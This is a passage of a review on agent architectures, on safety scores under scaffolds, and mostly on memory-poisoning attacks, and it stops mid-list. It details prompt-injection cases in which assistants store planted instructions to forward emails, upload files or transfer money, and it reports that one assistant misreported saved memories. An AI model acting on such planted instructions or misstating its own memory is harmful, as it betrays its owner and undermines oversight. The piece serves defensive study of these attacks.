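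The method should transfer best to tasks that involve few kinds of objects and actions, such as the online shop's refunds. Nobody could list in advance everything that an assistant answering arbitrary email might have to handle.

### Later work with Soar

The same group has since given language models more of the translation work. *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2024) shows that a model can turn a plain description of a class of problems into a semi-formal specification that an existing reasoning system can use. In 2025 the group also looked for design patterns from older architectures in today's language-model agents, partly to predict what those agents lack.

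Lindes, who belongs to the group, and Skiker describe a robot chef built around Soar. Soar would check the language model's answers against its knowledge of the kitchen and could ask the person before acting on a new fact. This design is mostly a plan. The project had done little to connect a language model to the robot, and their experiments were simple tests of whether ChatGPT could help with the robot's language problems.

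Other researchers have tried to avoid writing rules by hand. In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had one model write Soar rules for water-jug puzzles, such as measuring one litre with a three-litre and a five-litre jug. Soar ran the rules, and a second model read the record of the run and suggested improvements. On 100 puzzles, this produced working rules for 86% with Gemini models and 91% with Qwen. With one worked example and no feedback, the rates were 55% and 66%, and with no example they were zero. Removing the second model's feedback lowered the success rate by 23 percentage points.

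A basic set of hand-written rules solved 84% of the puzzles but needed about 27,000 decision cycles on average, compared with 14 to 16 for the generated rules. Yuan and colleagues had not optimised the hand-written set, so the comparison doesn't show that a model writes better rules than a skilled Soar programmer.

The check is weaker than it looks, at least outside puzzles, because it passes any rules that reach the goal, regardless of how they reach it. In the water-jug puzzle, neither the route nor a failed run does any harm. A shop testing refund rules this way would need a copy of its payment system and would also have to define which ways of closing a complaint are unacceptable.

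*NL2CA* (2025) also uses a model to write rules for a cognitive architecture, based on people's descriptions of their own experiences. *CogRec* (2025), a recommendation system, calls a model when Soar reaches an impasse, and chunking then turns the model's advice into a permanent rule. The impasse is a natural place to check the advice, since the agent has stopped for a known reason. Without a check, bad advice would become permanent too.

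### Hybrids with ACT-R and with beliefs, desires and intentions

A classical architecture combined with a language model can't always reject the model's output. *Cognitive LLMs* (2024) applies one such combination, LLM-ACTR, to manufacturing decisions. In LLM-ACTR, an ACT-R model simulates how people make repeated decisions and learn from them. The developers feed its internal representations into the last layers of an open language model and train the combined system to make the decisions. ACT-R influences each decision only before the language model answers, so it can't reject the answer.

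Belief-desire-intention agents are more like STARS. An intention is a plan the agent has committed to, and it persists until a stated condition makes the agent reconsider. Fan and Lan list this persistence as protection against goal drift in long tasks. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a strict division of labour, in which a model may suggest beliefs and draft plans but the architecture adopts, monitors and revises them by explicit rules.

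Some hybrids keep to this division. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) describes Lilobot, a rule-based conversational agent for training child-helpline staff. Its developers added language models to improve how it understands and phrases messages, but kept the rules in control of the training scenario's structure. Other hybrids involve the model in decisions. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, which states the conditions for each plan in ordinary language and uses a trained language model to judge whether the agent's beliefs satisfy them. A person can read these conditions, but a stranger's message might sway the model's judgment in a way that it could not affect a comparison of two numbers.

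### No test against an attacker

Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues tested their systems against an adversary. Their experiments measure whether the agent can use both the mistakes and the good suggestions of a non-adversarial model. Kirk and colleagues mention that a user could tell such a robot to hurt someone, but they considered the risk minimal while the work stayed in the laboratory.

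STARS would probably resist indirect prompt injection fairly well because its prompts contain only the task, the robot's location and the name of an object, which leaves a stranger almost nowhere to put an instruction. Even a hostile answer from the language model would have to parse as a goal about visible objects that the robot can handle. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, makes the related point that the older architectures Soar and ACT-R could assume firm boundaries between types of memory because they were closed systems that people built by hand.

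The robot chef would be more exposed to outside text. Lindes and Skiker want it to learn how to order new supplies, and if it read shops' web pages to do so, it would take in text that strangers wrote. If a product page contained an instruction to order forty bottles of an ordinary cooking oil, a check against the contents of the kitchen would not stop the robot from following it.

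## Safety scores with and without a scaffold

Soar made one robot more reliable on three tasks by rejecting proposals that didn't fit the room. Most published safety scores come from sending questions to a model without such a program, or scaffold, and grading the replies. If a scaffold changes how safely the same model answers, these scores are a poor guide to the safety of the agents people use. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested this by giving six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds.

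Gringras registered the hypotheses and the main analysis publicly before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. The six models, in their versions of February 2026, were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Of 62,808 answers, Gringras analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded answers had come from the wrong version of Gemini, which left that model without results on one of four benchmarks:

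- BBQ (800 questions) tests for social bias. Some of its passages contain the answer, and for the others the right choice is that nobody can tell.
- TruthfulQA (817 questions) asks about matters on which many people hold false beliefs.
- XSTest and OR-Bench, which Gringras combined (500 requests), test refusals. The model should refuse 125 harmful requests and answer 375 harmless ones that are easy to mistake for harmful.
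- The sycophancy benchmark (500 questions) puts pressure on the model to agree with a user's opinion. The safe answer resists the pressure.

Three of these are multiple-choice tests, which a program graded. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the refusals.

### The three scaffolds

The ReAct scaffold gives the model up to five rounds of reasoning, using a tool and reading the result. The only tools are a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search that covers only the question.

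In the multi-agent scaffold, the model drafts an answer and a second instance of the same model criticises it, with instructions to look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The first instance may then revise its answer once. This setup is close to the internal reviewer that Herd proposed.

In the map-reduce scaffold, one model call breaks the original question into sub-questions. Separate calls, the workers, each answer one sub-question without being given the original. The last call, the reducer, receives the original question and the workers' answers, then selects the final answer.

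### The average effects

Across all models and benchmarks, an average of 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% under the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% under map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.4 to 8.1.

A study can miss a difference because it is too small, so Gringras set a stricter test for the claim that a scaffold makes no practical difference. The whole 90% confidence interval for the scaffold's effect had to lie within two points of zero. The interval ran from −1.2 to −0.3 for ReAct and from −1.4 to −0.3 for the multi-agent scaffold, so both passed. Both scaffolds probably lower the average safety score slightly, but by less than Gringras thought could affect a decision to deploy.

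To express the loss in practical terms, Gringras borrowed a measure from medicine, the number needed to harm. Here it is the number of questions that must go through a scaffold, instead of directly to the model, to produce one extra unsafe answer:

NNH = 1 / |*p*(scaffold) − *p*(direct)| = 1 / 0.073 ≈ 14

The number is 133 for ReAct and 119 for the multi-agent scaffold. These are net figures, since some answers improve while others get worse, and they depend on the mix of questions. For map-reduce, the number is 5 on TruthfulQA and 12 on BBQ.

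Gringras also calculated how much of the variation in the results each factor explains. The choice of benchmark explains 15.1%, largely because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, with the share of direct answers that are safe ranging from 34% to 91%. The type of scaffold explains 0.5%, a figure that makes scaffolds look safer than they are. When each answer is scored as either safe or unsafe, most of the variation is between individual answers, so a seven-point fall in one of four conditions explains only about 0.5% of the total variation. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA varied by 47.5 points depending on the scaffold.

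### Effects that cancel out

The averages for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold are close to zero partly because gains on one benchmark offset losses on another. The table gives the change from direct prompting in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Safe when asked directly | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
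| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |

Only four of these twelve effects pass the two-point test. The multi-agent scaffold's loss on BBQ came from questions whose passage contains the answer. Accuracy on these fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, while accuracy on the unanswerable ones rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. The critic seems to have made the models less likely to name a person, even when the passage gave the answer.

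A follow-up experiment suggests that the critic's wording caused this. Gringras compared chains of the same four model calls with milder or stricter instructions. With the mildest wording, BBQ scores stayed within four points of the direct result. Strict instructions to check for bias lowered all six models' BBQ scores, by between 2 points (Opus) and 22 (Mistral). Strict instructions to check for misconceptions raised all six scores on TruthfulQA, by up to 19 points. A critic's effect on safety therefore depends heavily on what it is told to look for, and warning it against one fault can introduce a different one.

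Map-reduce improved scores on the refusal benchmark, where GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 37% of harmless requests instead of 57%. But Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful requests, 83% instead of 94%. Because the benchmark has three harmless requests for every harmful one, a scaffold that makes a model more compliant in general can raise its safety score.

### Map-reduce loses part of the question

Suppose a passage describes a nurse and a builder waiting for a bus, and the question is which of them was late for work. The options are the nurse, the builder and "cannot be determined". A worker might receive only the sub-question "Who was probably late?", with no indication that "cannot be determined" is an option. The reducer receives all three options, but it also receives the worker's confident guess. Under map-reduce, DeepSeek's share of biased choices on BBQ's unanswerable questions rose from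 2.7% to 28.9%.

Gringras traced what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. Half of the original tasks contained answer options, but options appeared in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. Gringras then built a version that gave every worker the options and told it to consider them, and ran it on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
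|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

For Opus, for example, the options brought back 29 of the 32 safe answers that map-reduce had lost.

Part of the fall therefore comes from a change in what the test measures, since a worker without the options is no longer taking a multiple-choice test. In a separate experiment, Gringras put 220 questions to five models in both formats. Compared with multiple-choice answers, open-ended answers scored 5 points higher on BBQ, 6 on TruthfulQA and 20 on sycophancy, but 9 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Some of these gaps may come from the grading, because a program graded the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open-ended ones.

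An open-ended format alone should have raised BBQ and TruthfulQA scores, so it does not easily explain these gaps. The scores more likely fell because the reducer had to turn the workers' answers to incomplete questions into one of the original options. Gringras says the data cannot separate the effect of the format from the effect of worse reasoning.

Splitting the work among several calls does little harm if each worker receives the whole question. In the format experiment, three workers received the full question and a fourth call combined their answers. This scaffold got 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice answers right, as many as direct prompting. The workers in a map-reduce chain built with LangChain, a popular agent toolkit, also received the original question. The chain lost 4 points on 50 BBQ questions, on which Gringras's version lost 28 with the same model.

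The original map-reduce scaffold would still give users worse answers, whatever the cause. An agent with separate parts can fail in the same way whenever one part passes on too little information. If the online shop's agent sent a worker the question "Was the kettle faulty?" without the date of purchase, the worker could not detect that the refund period had ended. Gringras recommends that auditors check which instructions reach each call. A scaffold that logs the full prompt of every call makes this check easy.

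### Opposite effects on the same questions

The map-reduce scaffold barely changed the average sycophancy score, but Opus 4.6's score fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8% on the same 500 questions.

Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions that each model wrote. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in half of its sets of sub-questions, and Llama 4 in a quarter. Opus resisted the user's opinion 46% of the time when its sub-questions left these details out, almost as often as when asked directly, but 19% of the time when they included them. For Llama 4, the rates were 36% and 12%. Splitting the task may help when it removes the user's opinion and hurt when it turns that opinion into a separate question. However, this is only a correlation, which Gringras found after the fact by matching word patterns, and the questions in which a model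 repeats the user's views may be harder. Llama 4 also had more room to improve, since it started at 11%.

The models differ on the other benchmarks too. Across all the questions they answered, map-reduce lowered the scores of Opus and DeepSeek by about 15 points each and those of GPT-5.2 and Mistral by 6 to 7, while it raised those of Gemini and Llama 4 by about one. A developer therefore cannot assume that a scaffold tested with one model is equally safe with another.

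### Household robots: safer or just less capable?

Gringras cites two earlier studies that found much larger effects of architecture. One of them, *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024), tested nine designs of robot agent on 750 tasks in a simulated home, 450 of them hazardous. Some of the hazardous instructions were explicit, such as breaking a vase. When every design used GPT-4, the share of these explicit tasks that the agents carried out ranged from 16% for CoELA to 60% for Lota-Bench. Yin and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more for safety than the choice of language model.

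The agents rarely refused hazardous tasks. The most cautious design, based on ReAct, refused only 10% of the explicit ones, and most designs refused none. To distinguish caution from incompetence, Yin and colleagues compared hazardous tasks with harmless ones of similar length. If an agent completes a share *θ* of the harmless tasks it accepts, and recognises the danger in a share *α* of the hazardous tasks it accepts, it should complete *θ*(1 − *α*) of the hazardous ones. An agent that completed 70% of harmless tasks and 50% of hazardous ones would have deliberately failed 20% of the hazardous ones. The method assumes that the two sets are equally difficult. By this estimate, refusals and deliberate failures together never exceeded about a quarter of the hazardous tasks, and poor planning prevented more harm than caution did. CoELA, the design with the lowest risk, also left 96% of long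 tasks unfinished.

The long tasks are a better measure of safe and useful behaviour. Each of the 50 tasks included a safety condition, such as turning off a stove burner within two steps of turning it on. KARMA, a design with long-term and short-term memory, completed 70% of them safely, more than any other design. Yin and colleagues credit its memory, but KARMA also differs from the other designs in other ways. They also raised the safe completion rate of another design, ProgPrompt, from 50% to 84% by adding ReAct's reasoning, a different set of skills and a description of the scene, but it refused hazardous requests about as often as before.

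In another test, GPT-4 reviewed each planned step and stopped the robot if it judged the step unsafe. This blocked some hazardous actions, but it also stopped many harmless tasks and had almost no benefit on long tasks.

### Searching for a safe scaffold

The other study, *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025), searched for new designs rather than comparing existing ones. It started with seven hand-designed scaffolds, written as short programs. A language model altered or combined them to produce ten new ones in each of 20 generations. The search favoured those with the best trade-offs between a capability test and a safety test. The safety test consisted of harmful requests that attackers' techniques had made harder to refuse.

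The hand-designed scaffolds gave safe answers to between 18% and 41% of these requests. Rosser and Foerster ran the search three times, with a different capability test each time, and the scaffolds they selected reached 86%, 84% and 49%. They report an average relative gain of 79.4% over the best hand-designed scaffold, which is about 32 percentage points.

Some of this gain came with lower scores on other measures. One scaffold, excluded from the final selection, reached 95% on safety largely by refusing anything outside its subject, and its score for helpful answers fell to about 50%. The selected scaffold with the 86% safety score scored 62 on the reading test, while the best hand-designed one scored 78. The safety scores also seem unstable. In a second experiment with reversed scoring, one hand-designed scaffold that had given 18% safe answers gave the equivalent of 54%.

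These results are compatible with the small average effects that Gringras found for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold. Gringras tested ordinary scaffolds that had not been selected for their safety scores, whereas Rosser and Foerster picked the best of about 200 candidates in each run. When they selected for capability alone, safety changed little. Their search could also add safety instructions, an ethics reviewer or a default refusal, so the gain comes from wording as well as structure. Yin and colleagues measured completed actions, so any design that planned badly looked safer. A scaffold can have a large effect on a safety score, but neither study shows that dividing an agent into parts makes it safer.

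### How much this applies to real agents

Gringras's benchmarks are proxies for agent safety. They measure bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals in a reply to one question, not whether an agent deceives its owner, breaks into a computer or pays the wrong person. The results also depend on the prompts in each scaffold. Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, wrote much of the experiment's code, but map-reduce still lowered the average score by 5.6 points when Gringras left Opus out.

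A more serious limit is that none of the three scaffolds was a full agent with tools, a lasting memory and a loop that chooses among actions. None could search the web or a database. The ReAct scaffold called the model again only after it used a tool, which happened in 3,517 of 14,441 runs. In the other three-quarters, it called the model only once, so the near-zero average for ReAct is weak evidence about agents that read email or run code. The scaffolds also kept nothing from one question to the next, so these scores could not reflect the harm done when an agent saves a false note in one session and relies on it in another.

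## An email assistant with three kinds of memory

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, which includes a case study of an email assistant. Giorgio Severi led the work. The assistant had all three of CoALA's long-term memory stores (semantic, episodic and procedural) and could decide what to write to them.

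### One false instruction and thirty test emails

The red team built the assistant with LangGraph, a toolkit for agents, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each email, the assistant could reply, ignore it or notify its owner. It had tools for searching its memories and adding to them, and additions needed no approval.

The test set contained 30 emails, ten for each expected action. All ten that called for a reply concerned the company's internal code and APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data). Before any of these, the assistant received another email that looked like ordinary work but contained a false instruction to send copies of correspondence about code and APIs to someone outside the company. The assistant stored the instruction in its semantic memory.

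The attack succeeded if the assistant later forwarded the email to the outsider, which happened with four of the ten emails. In the other six cases, the assistant replied without looking in its memory. The red team then changed the assistant's standing instructions, telling it to search its memory before replying to any email and to save new information relevant to its owner's work. After that, the assistant forwarded more than 80% of the emails.

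These numbers are rough. Four successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%, and the red team does not state how many trials produced the second figure. The new instructions encouraged both reading and writing, but since the earlier failures all came from not reading, more frequent reading probably explains most of the increase.

### Why better use of memory made the attack worse

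The attack has to get through three steps:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(followed, if retrieved)

At first, the second factor was low. A developer would normally treat this as a bug, because an assistant that skips its memory may also forget that its owner is on leave. The red team applied the obvious fix and made the assistant check its memory every time. But the assistant didn't check where entries had come from, so it also retrieved the false entry more reliably. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes this as a general tension, in which agents that readily write to and retrieve from memory do better on long tasks but also give attackers more openings.

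Having three separate memories didn't protect the assistant, because the false entry was an instruction stored among the facts in semantic memory. When Sumers and colleagues warn about writes to procedural memory, they assume that an entry in another store can't act as an instruction. In Soar, a fact in semantic memory does nothing until a rule uses it, but GPT-4o received the entry as text in its prompt and followed it.

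The red team noticed no effect on emails outside the attacker's subject. An invitation to lunch is unlikely to bring up a memory about APIs, and the instruction wouldn't apply to it anyway. Even for the affected emails, the original sender could still get a normal reply, so a developer who tested only the quality of the replies could miss the attack. With one version of the instruction, the assistant often mentioned the forwarding in its reply, which made it easy to spot, but with another it did not. Checking the record of sent messages would be a better way to detect the forwarding.

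### Approval before writing

The red team recommends two remedies but tested neither. One is authenticated writing, in which a person or a system outside the assistant must validate every change to memory. An owner who saw the proposed entry and the email it came from would probably have rejected the entry.

Approving each new memory takes the owner's time and attention. Suppose an assistant reads 60 emails a day and tries to save something from every fifth one. It would ask for approval 12 times a day, almost always for something harmless. As with the Soar robot's suggestions, the owner may start to approve requests without reading them, a risk that the taxonomy also lists. Some false entries, such as a supplier's new phone number, are also hard to recognise. Often nobody is there to ask, because assistants usually update their memories outside the conversation with the user, as *Guarding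 AI Memory* (Microsoft, 2026) notes.

Software could do the checking instead. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested a four-stage filter in Aegis, an open-source memory system. It caught 83% of indirect prompt injections and wrongly flagged only 1.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious words. But it stopped none of 360 plain false statements, such as a wrong count of the user's playlists. Those statements made up 1.2% of the memory and cut accuracy on LongMemEval, a test of long-term recall, from 85% to 30%. Karunanidhi argues that no filter can catch such statements from the text alone, since it would need the right answer to compare them with.

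The email assistant's false entry was an instruction, so this kind of filter might have caught it. The online shop's false note, that a customer no longer needs to send photos, would be harder to catch because it reads like any other fact about a customer.

The taxonomy also suggests controlling the format of entries. If the memory has fields only for names, phone numbers and time zones, the assistant can't store a forwarding rule in it, but this also rules out most of what makes a flexible memory useful.

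### Checks at retrieval

The red team's other remedy, contextual validation, is to check whether a retrieved memory is relevant and accurate before it affects what the assistant does. This doesn't interrupt the user, and it can catch false entries already in memory, but it may also withhold true ones.

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested memory checks on an assistant that nobody attacked, so every removal was a false alarm. A model judged each memory that the assistant retrieved while answering 255 questions about five long conversations. Over three runs, the model dropped only 2.2% of these memories. But the assistant retrieved ten memories per question, so the model dropped at least one for 14.9% of questions. In a blind audit of 50 dropped memories, the content justified dropping only two.

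These errors had no detectable effect on accuracy, which changed by +0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to +3.8), and the check used 3% more tokens. A model that screened text before storage was less intrusive, blocking 0.4% of conversation turns and using 1.5% more tokens. The retrieval check had less context, since it saw each memory without the question or the conversation the memory came from. Bhowmik measured only the drawbacks of these checks, not how many attacks they stop.

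Another option is to rank memories partly by provenance, so that those from untrusted sources come lower. Aegis does this with a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁ × similarity to the question + *w*₂ × trust in the source

With the original weights, an untrusted memory could still outrank a trusted one if its similarity was more than 0.175 higher. The false statements gained 0.32 in similarity, and the ranking gave no detectable protection. Karunanidhi then raised the weight on trust until an untrusted memory lost 0.245 points. Because similarity could contribute at most 0.45 points, an untrusted memory now needed a similarity lead of about 0.54 to outrank a trusted one. In a memory store whose untrusted content was mostly harmless, this raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70%. But when the correct answers themselves came from untrusted sources, accuracy fell to 4%, because the ranking excluded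 all of the evidence.

An email assistant is close to that last case, since much of what it should remember comes from other people. For the attack that the red team tested, limiting the assistant's actions would probably have fewer drawbacks. The scaffold could ask the owner before sending anything to a new address outside the company, regardless of what the memory contained. This wouldn't prevent false or biased answers, which require no unusual action.

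### Delayed poisoning in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

The red team's assistant was a test system with one model. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, May 2026) studied the same kind of attack on models behind widely used assistants. In this study, the attacker's text is in a document that the user gives the assistant, such as a news article or a contract, and the false memory is about the user.

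Some of the false memories concerned preferences, beliefs or personal details, such as the user preferring a certain brand. Others were meant to change what an agent does, such as a memory that the user wants exported files uploaded to a particular address. The researchers used 700 pairs of documents and false memories to test storage, and 400 of those memories to test later effects. In half of the later conversations, the user's request was related to the false memory.

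The table gives the results for related requests, with 100 cases per model for each type of memory. A separate model chose which memories to retrieve. The first four columns of figures are for memories meant to change an agent's actions:

| Model | Stored | Retrieved, if stored | Acted on, if retrieved | All three steps | All three steps, preferences and beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 90% | 86% | 63% | 41% |
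| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 99% | 83% | 65% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 100% | 100% | 3% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 97% | 95% | 60% | 74% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83% | 98% | 82% | 66% | 69% |

The attack succeeded in at most 5% of cases when the request was unrelated to the false memory, so most other work would look normal, as with the email assistant.

Claude's rate was only 3% almost entirely because it stored just three of the 100 false memories about actions. It retrieved and acted on all three. When the researchers put such memories into its store themselves, Claude acted on 60% of those it retrieved for related requests. It was much less cautious with false memories about preferences and beliefs, and stored 72% of them.

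The scaffold made a large difference too. Pulipaka and colleagues ran three of the models in imitations of each company's setup, changing the system prompt, the memory tool, the position of memories in the prompt and the presentation of documents. The table shows how often each model stored the false memory, in 100 cases covering both types:

| Model | OpenAI-style setup | Anthropic-style setup | Google-style setup |
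|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 went from almost always storing the false memory to almost never doing so, with no change to the model. This is good evidence that the program around a model can protect its memory. But the researchers had to reconstruct parts of these setups from leaked or inferred prompts, and the test doesn't show which of the four changes mattered. An attacker might also adapt to a new setup.

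In their tests of defences, the most successful prompt told the assistant to write to memory only when the user's own typed message asked for it, a light form of authenticated writing that needs no extra approval. On Kimi, this cut the storage of false preferences and beliefs from 95% to 6%, but an attack designed with knowledge of the defence brought the rate back up to 65%. On GPT-5.5, the same adaptation raised the rate from 1% to 15%. The assistants still saved things when users asked directly. However, an assistant following this rule no longer picks up useful facts from documents on its own, and the researchers did not measure how much users lose as a result.

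The researchers tried 25 attacks per assistant on the live websites to check whether the problem extended beyond their test setup. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. These results show that the products could store false memories from documents, but they are not general success rates, because the researchers picked attacks that had already worked on the same model in the laboratory. Gemini sometimes reported saving a memory when none was visible in its settings, so an assistant's statements about what it has stored are poor evidence for an audit.

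### Companies that plant recommendations

By then, businesses were already trying something similar on their own customers. *Manipulating AI Memory for Profit* (Microsoft, February 2026) describes the practice. A website offers a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

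Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind among links in email traffic. They came from 31 legitimate businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One of the businesses sold security products. Free tools for making such buttons were marketed as a way to get AI assistants to mention a website more often.

The report counts attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Microsoft says the effect of these attempts varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours people had reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot. The findings therefore show that companies have a motive and the means to bias assistants, but not how many people received biased advice.

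Provenance checks can also miss this method, because when a visitor clicks the button, the company's text arrives as the visitor's own message. A scaffold that labels the text "from the user" would treat it as trusted, and a rule that allows writing to memory only at the user's request would not block it. To prevent this, the assistant would have to show the proposed memory to the user before saving it. Microsoft advises users to check where such links lead, look through their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. This leaves the checking to people who may not know that their assistant has a memory.

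By June 2026, Microsoft's plans for Microsoft 365 Copilot included versions of both types of check. Classifiers remove malicious instructions before anything enters memory, and another check compares each explicit write with what the user wanted. For retrieval, Microsoft says an assistant should recheck a memory for relevance, age and tampering before using it. The company gives no figures for how many attacks these measures stop or how many useful memories they block. Copilot also records memory updates in the customer organisation's audit log, so if a recommendation looks suspicious months later, an investigator can see when memories were changed.

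## How the design of memory changes the effect of a poisoned entry

Pulipaka and colleagues showed that the program around a model can protect its memory, but they did not show which part of the design protected it. Three later benchmarks, all from 2026, come closer to identifying that part because they track a false entry from when an agent reads it to when it changes what the agent does.

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash and colleagues describe a long-term memory as a store of entries, a write rule *W* that turns what the agent has read and done into new entries, and a retrieval rule *R* that selects entries for a new request. Over a series of sessions, this gives:

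context supplied to session *t* = *R*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

memory after session *t* = *W*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ)

Here *M* is the content of the store, *x* is the user's request, and *τ* is the record of the session, including any emails or web pages the agent opened. An outside attacker controls only a few lines of one *τ*. These lines do harm later only if *W* saves them to the store, *R* retrieves them, and the model acts on them.

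### Four ways into the store

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which text enters memory. The channels differ in what starts the write and what decides its content. The online shop's false note, that a customer no longer needs to send photos, could arise through any of them:

| Channel | What starts the write | What decides the content | The shop's false note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | That text | The email asks the agent to save the claim |
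| Standing policy | Any content the agent reads, if its system prompt tells it to save useful information | The model's judgement of what is useful | The email mentions the claim in passing, and the agent thinks it worth keeping |
| Summary | The context window fills up, or the session ends | The summarising prompt and the model | The claim appears several times, so the summary includes it |
| Skill | The agent notices a reusable procedure in a task it has just finished | The model's judgement of which steps belong | The agent pays one refund without a photo and saves these steps as its method |

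Only the explicit-instruction channel requires text that looks like a command. In the other three, the model selects what to keep, so a false claim can be stored because it seems relevant. Outside text also counts towards the length limit that triggers a summary, so a stranger can influence when the agent summarises. Poisoned skills probably have the most serious effects because skills are instructions for how the agent should act.

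Each channel needs its own control. For example, a rule that only the user may ask the agent to remember something does not control what enters memory through summaries. Dash and colleagues recommend narrowing write policies, recording the provenance of every entry, and keeping trusted and untrusted text apart in summaries, but they did not test these measures.

### OpenClaw and Hermes

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks, and ran it on OpenClaw and on Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research. They hid each attack in material, such as a file or an email, that the agent handled during an ordinary task. Afterwards, a language model checked whether the agent's memory contained the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. In a new session, the user made a related request, and the language model checked whether the agent's response followed the instruction.

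On average across the types of attack, OpenClaw stored 34.25% of the hostile instructions, and 17.40% of those it stored influenced the later session. For Hermes, the figures were 66.67% and 64.70%. The paper calls the second figure retrieval success, but an entry counts only if it affects the response, so the figure covers both retrieving the entry and following it. The table multiplies the two rates to estimate how often the whole attack worked:

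| Type of attack | OpenClaw: stored | Influence, if stored | Both | Hermes: stored | Influence, if stored | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 37% |
| Command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70% |
| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59% |
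| Plausible false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 4% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26% |
| Task that becomes a skill | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36% |

With explicit commands, the whole attack worked about 8% of the time on OpenClaw (18.25% stored × 44.23% of those effective) and 37% on Hermes (42.67% × 86.33%). Hermes stored 2.3 times as many of these commands, and each stored command was about twice as likely to have an effect. But with commands that wait for the user's agreement, the two agents stored similar shares, so nearly all of the gap in success between them arose after storage.

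Dash and colleagues attribute the difference in storage mainly to Hermes's standing policy of saving information more freely. They attribute the difference in influence to automatic loading. According to the *Persistent Memory* page of Nous Research's documentation for the agent, Hermes keeps its memory in two files of at most 2,200 and 1,375 characters and copies both into the system prompt at the start of every session. A false entry in these files reaches the model whatever the user asks about.

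The explanation for OpenClaw is less certain. Dash and colleagues write that it retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. But according to OpenClaw's documentation, its main memory file loads at the start of each session, and *ZoneClaw* (2026) also describes memory files that OpenClaw reloads at startup. Dash and colleagues may have used a different version, or the false entries may have been in notes that do not load automatically. Automatic loading remains a likely cause of Hermes's high rates, but they did not switch it off in Hermes or vary it in OpenClaw. Hermes's design also makes oversight easier, because its two files hold roughly 600 words in total and an owner can read the agent's entire factual memory in a few minutes.

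Both agents used GPT-OSS-120B, which makes the comparison between them fairer, but the rates could be very different with another model. For email, Slack and web pages, the researchers put the hostile text directly into the prompt, with a label and an instruction to treat it as untrusted. An agent that fetched the same text itself might be less careful.

### Following an entry through later sessions

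OpenClaw and Hermes differ in much more than their memory, whereas *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) tested the same agent with five different memory systems. The agent worked through 155 series of tasks, each with 3 to 60 sessions, using tools for office work, travel, banking and Slack. In the main tests, the attacker's text appeared once, in the result of a tool call during the first session. The text was an instruction to take a recognisable action, such as transferring $10 to a particular account. All later sessions were ordinary work.

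Yang and colleagues measured five things:

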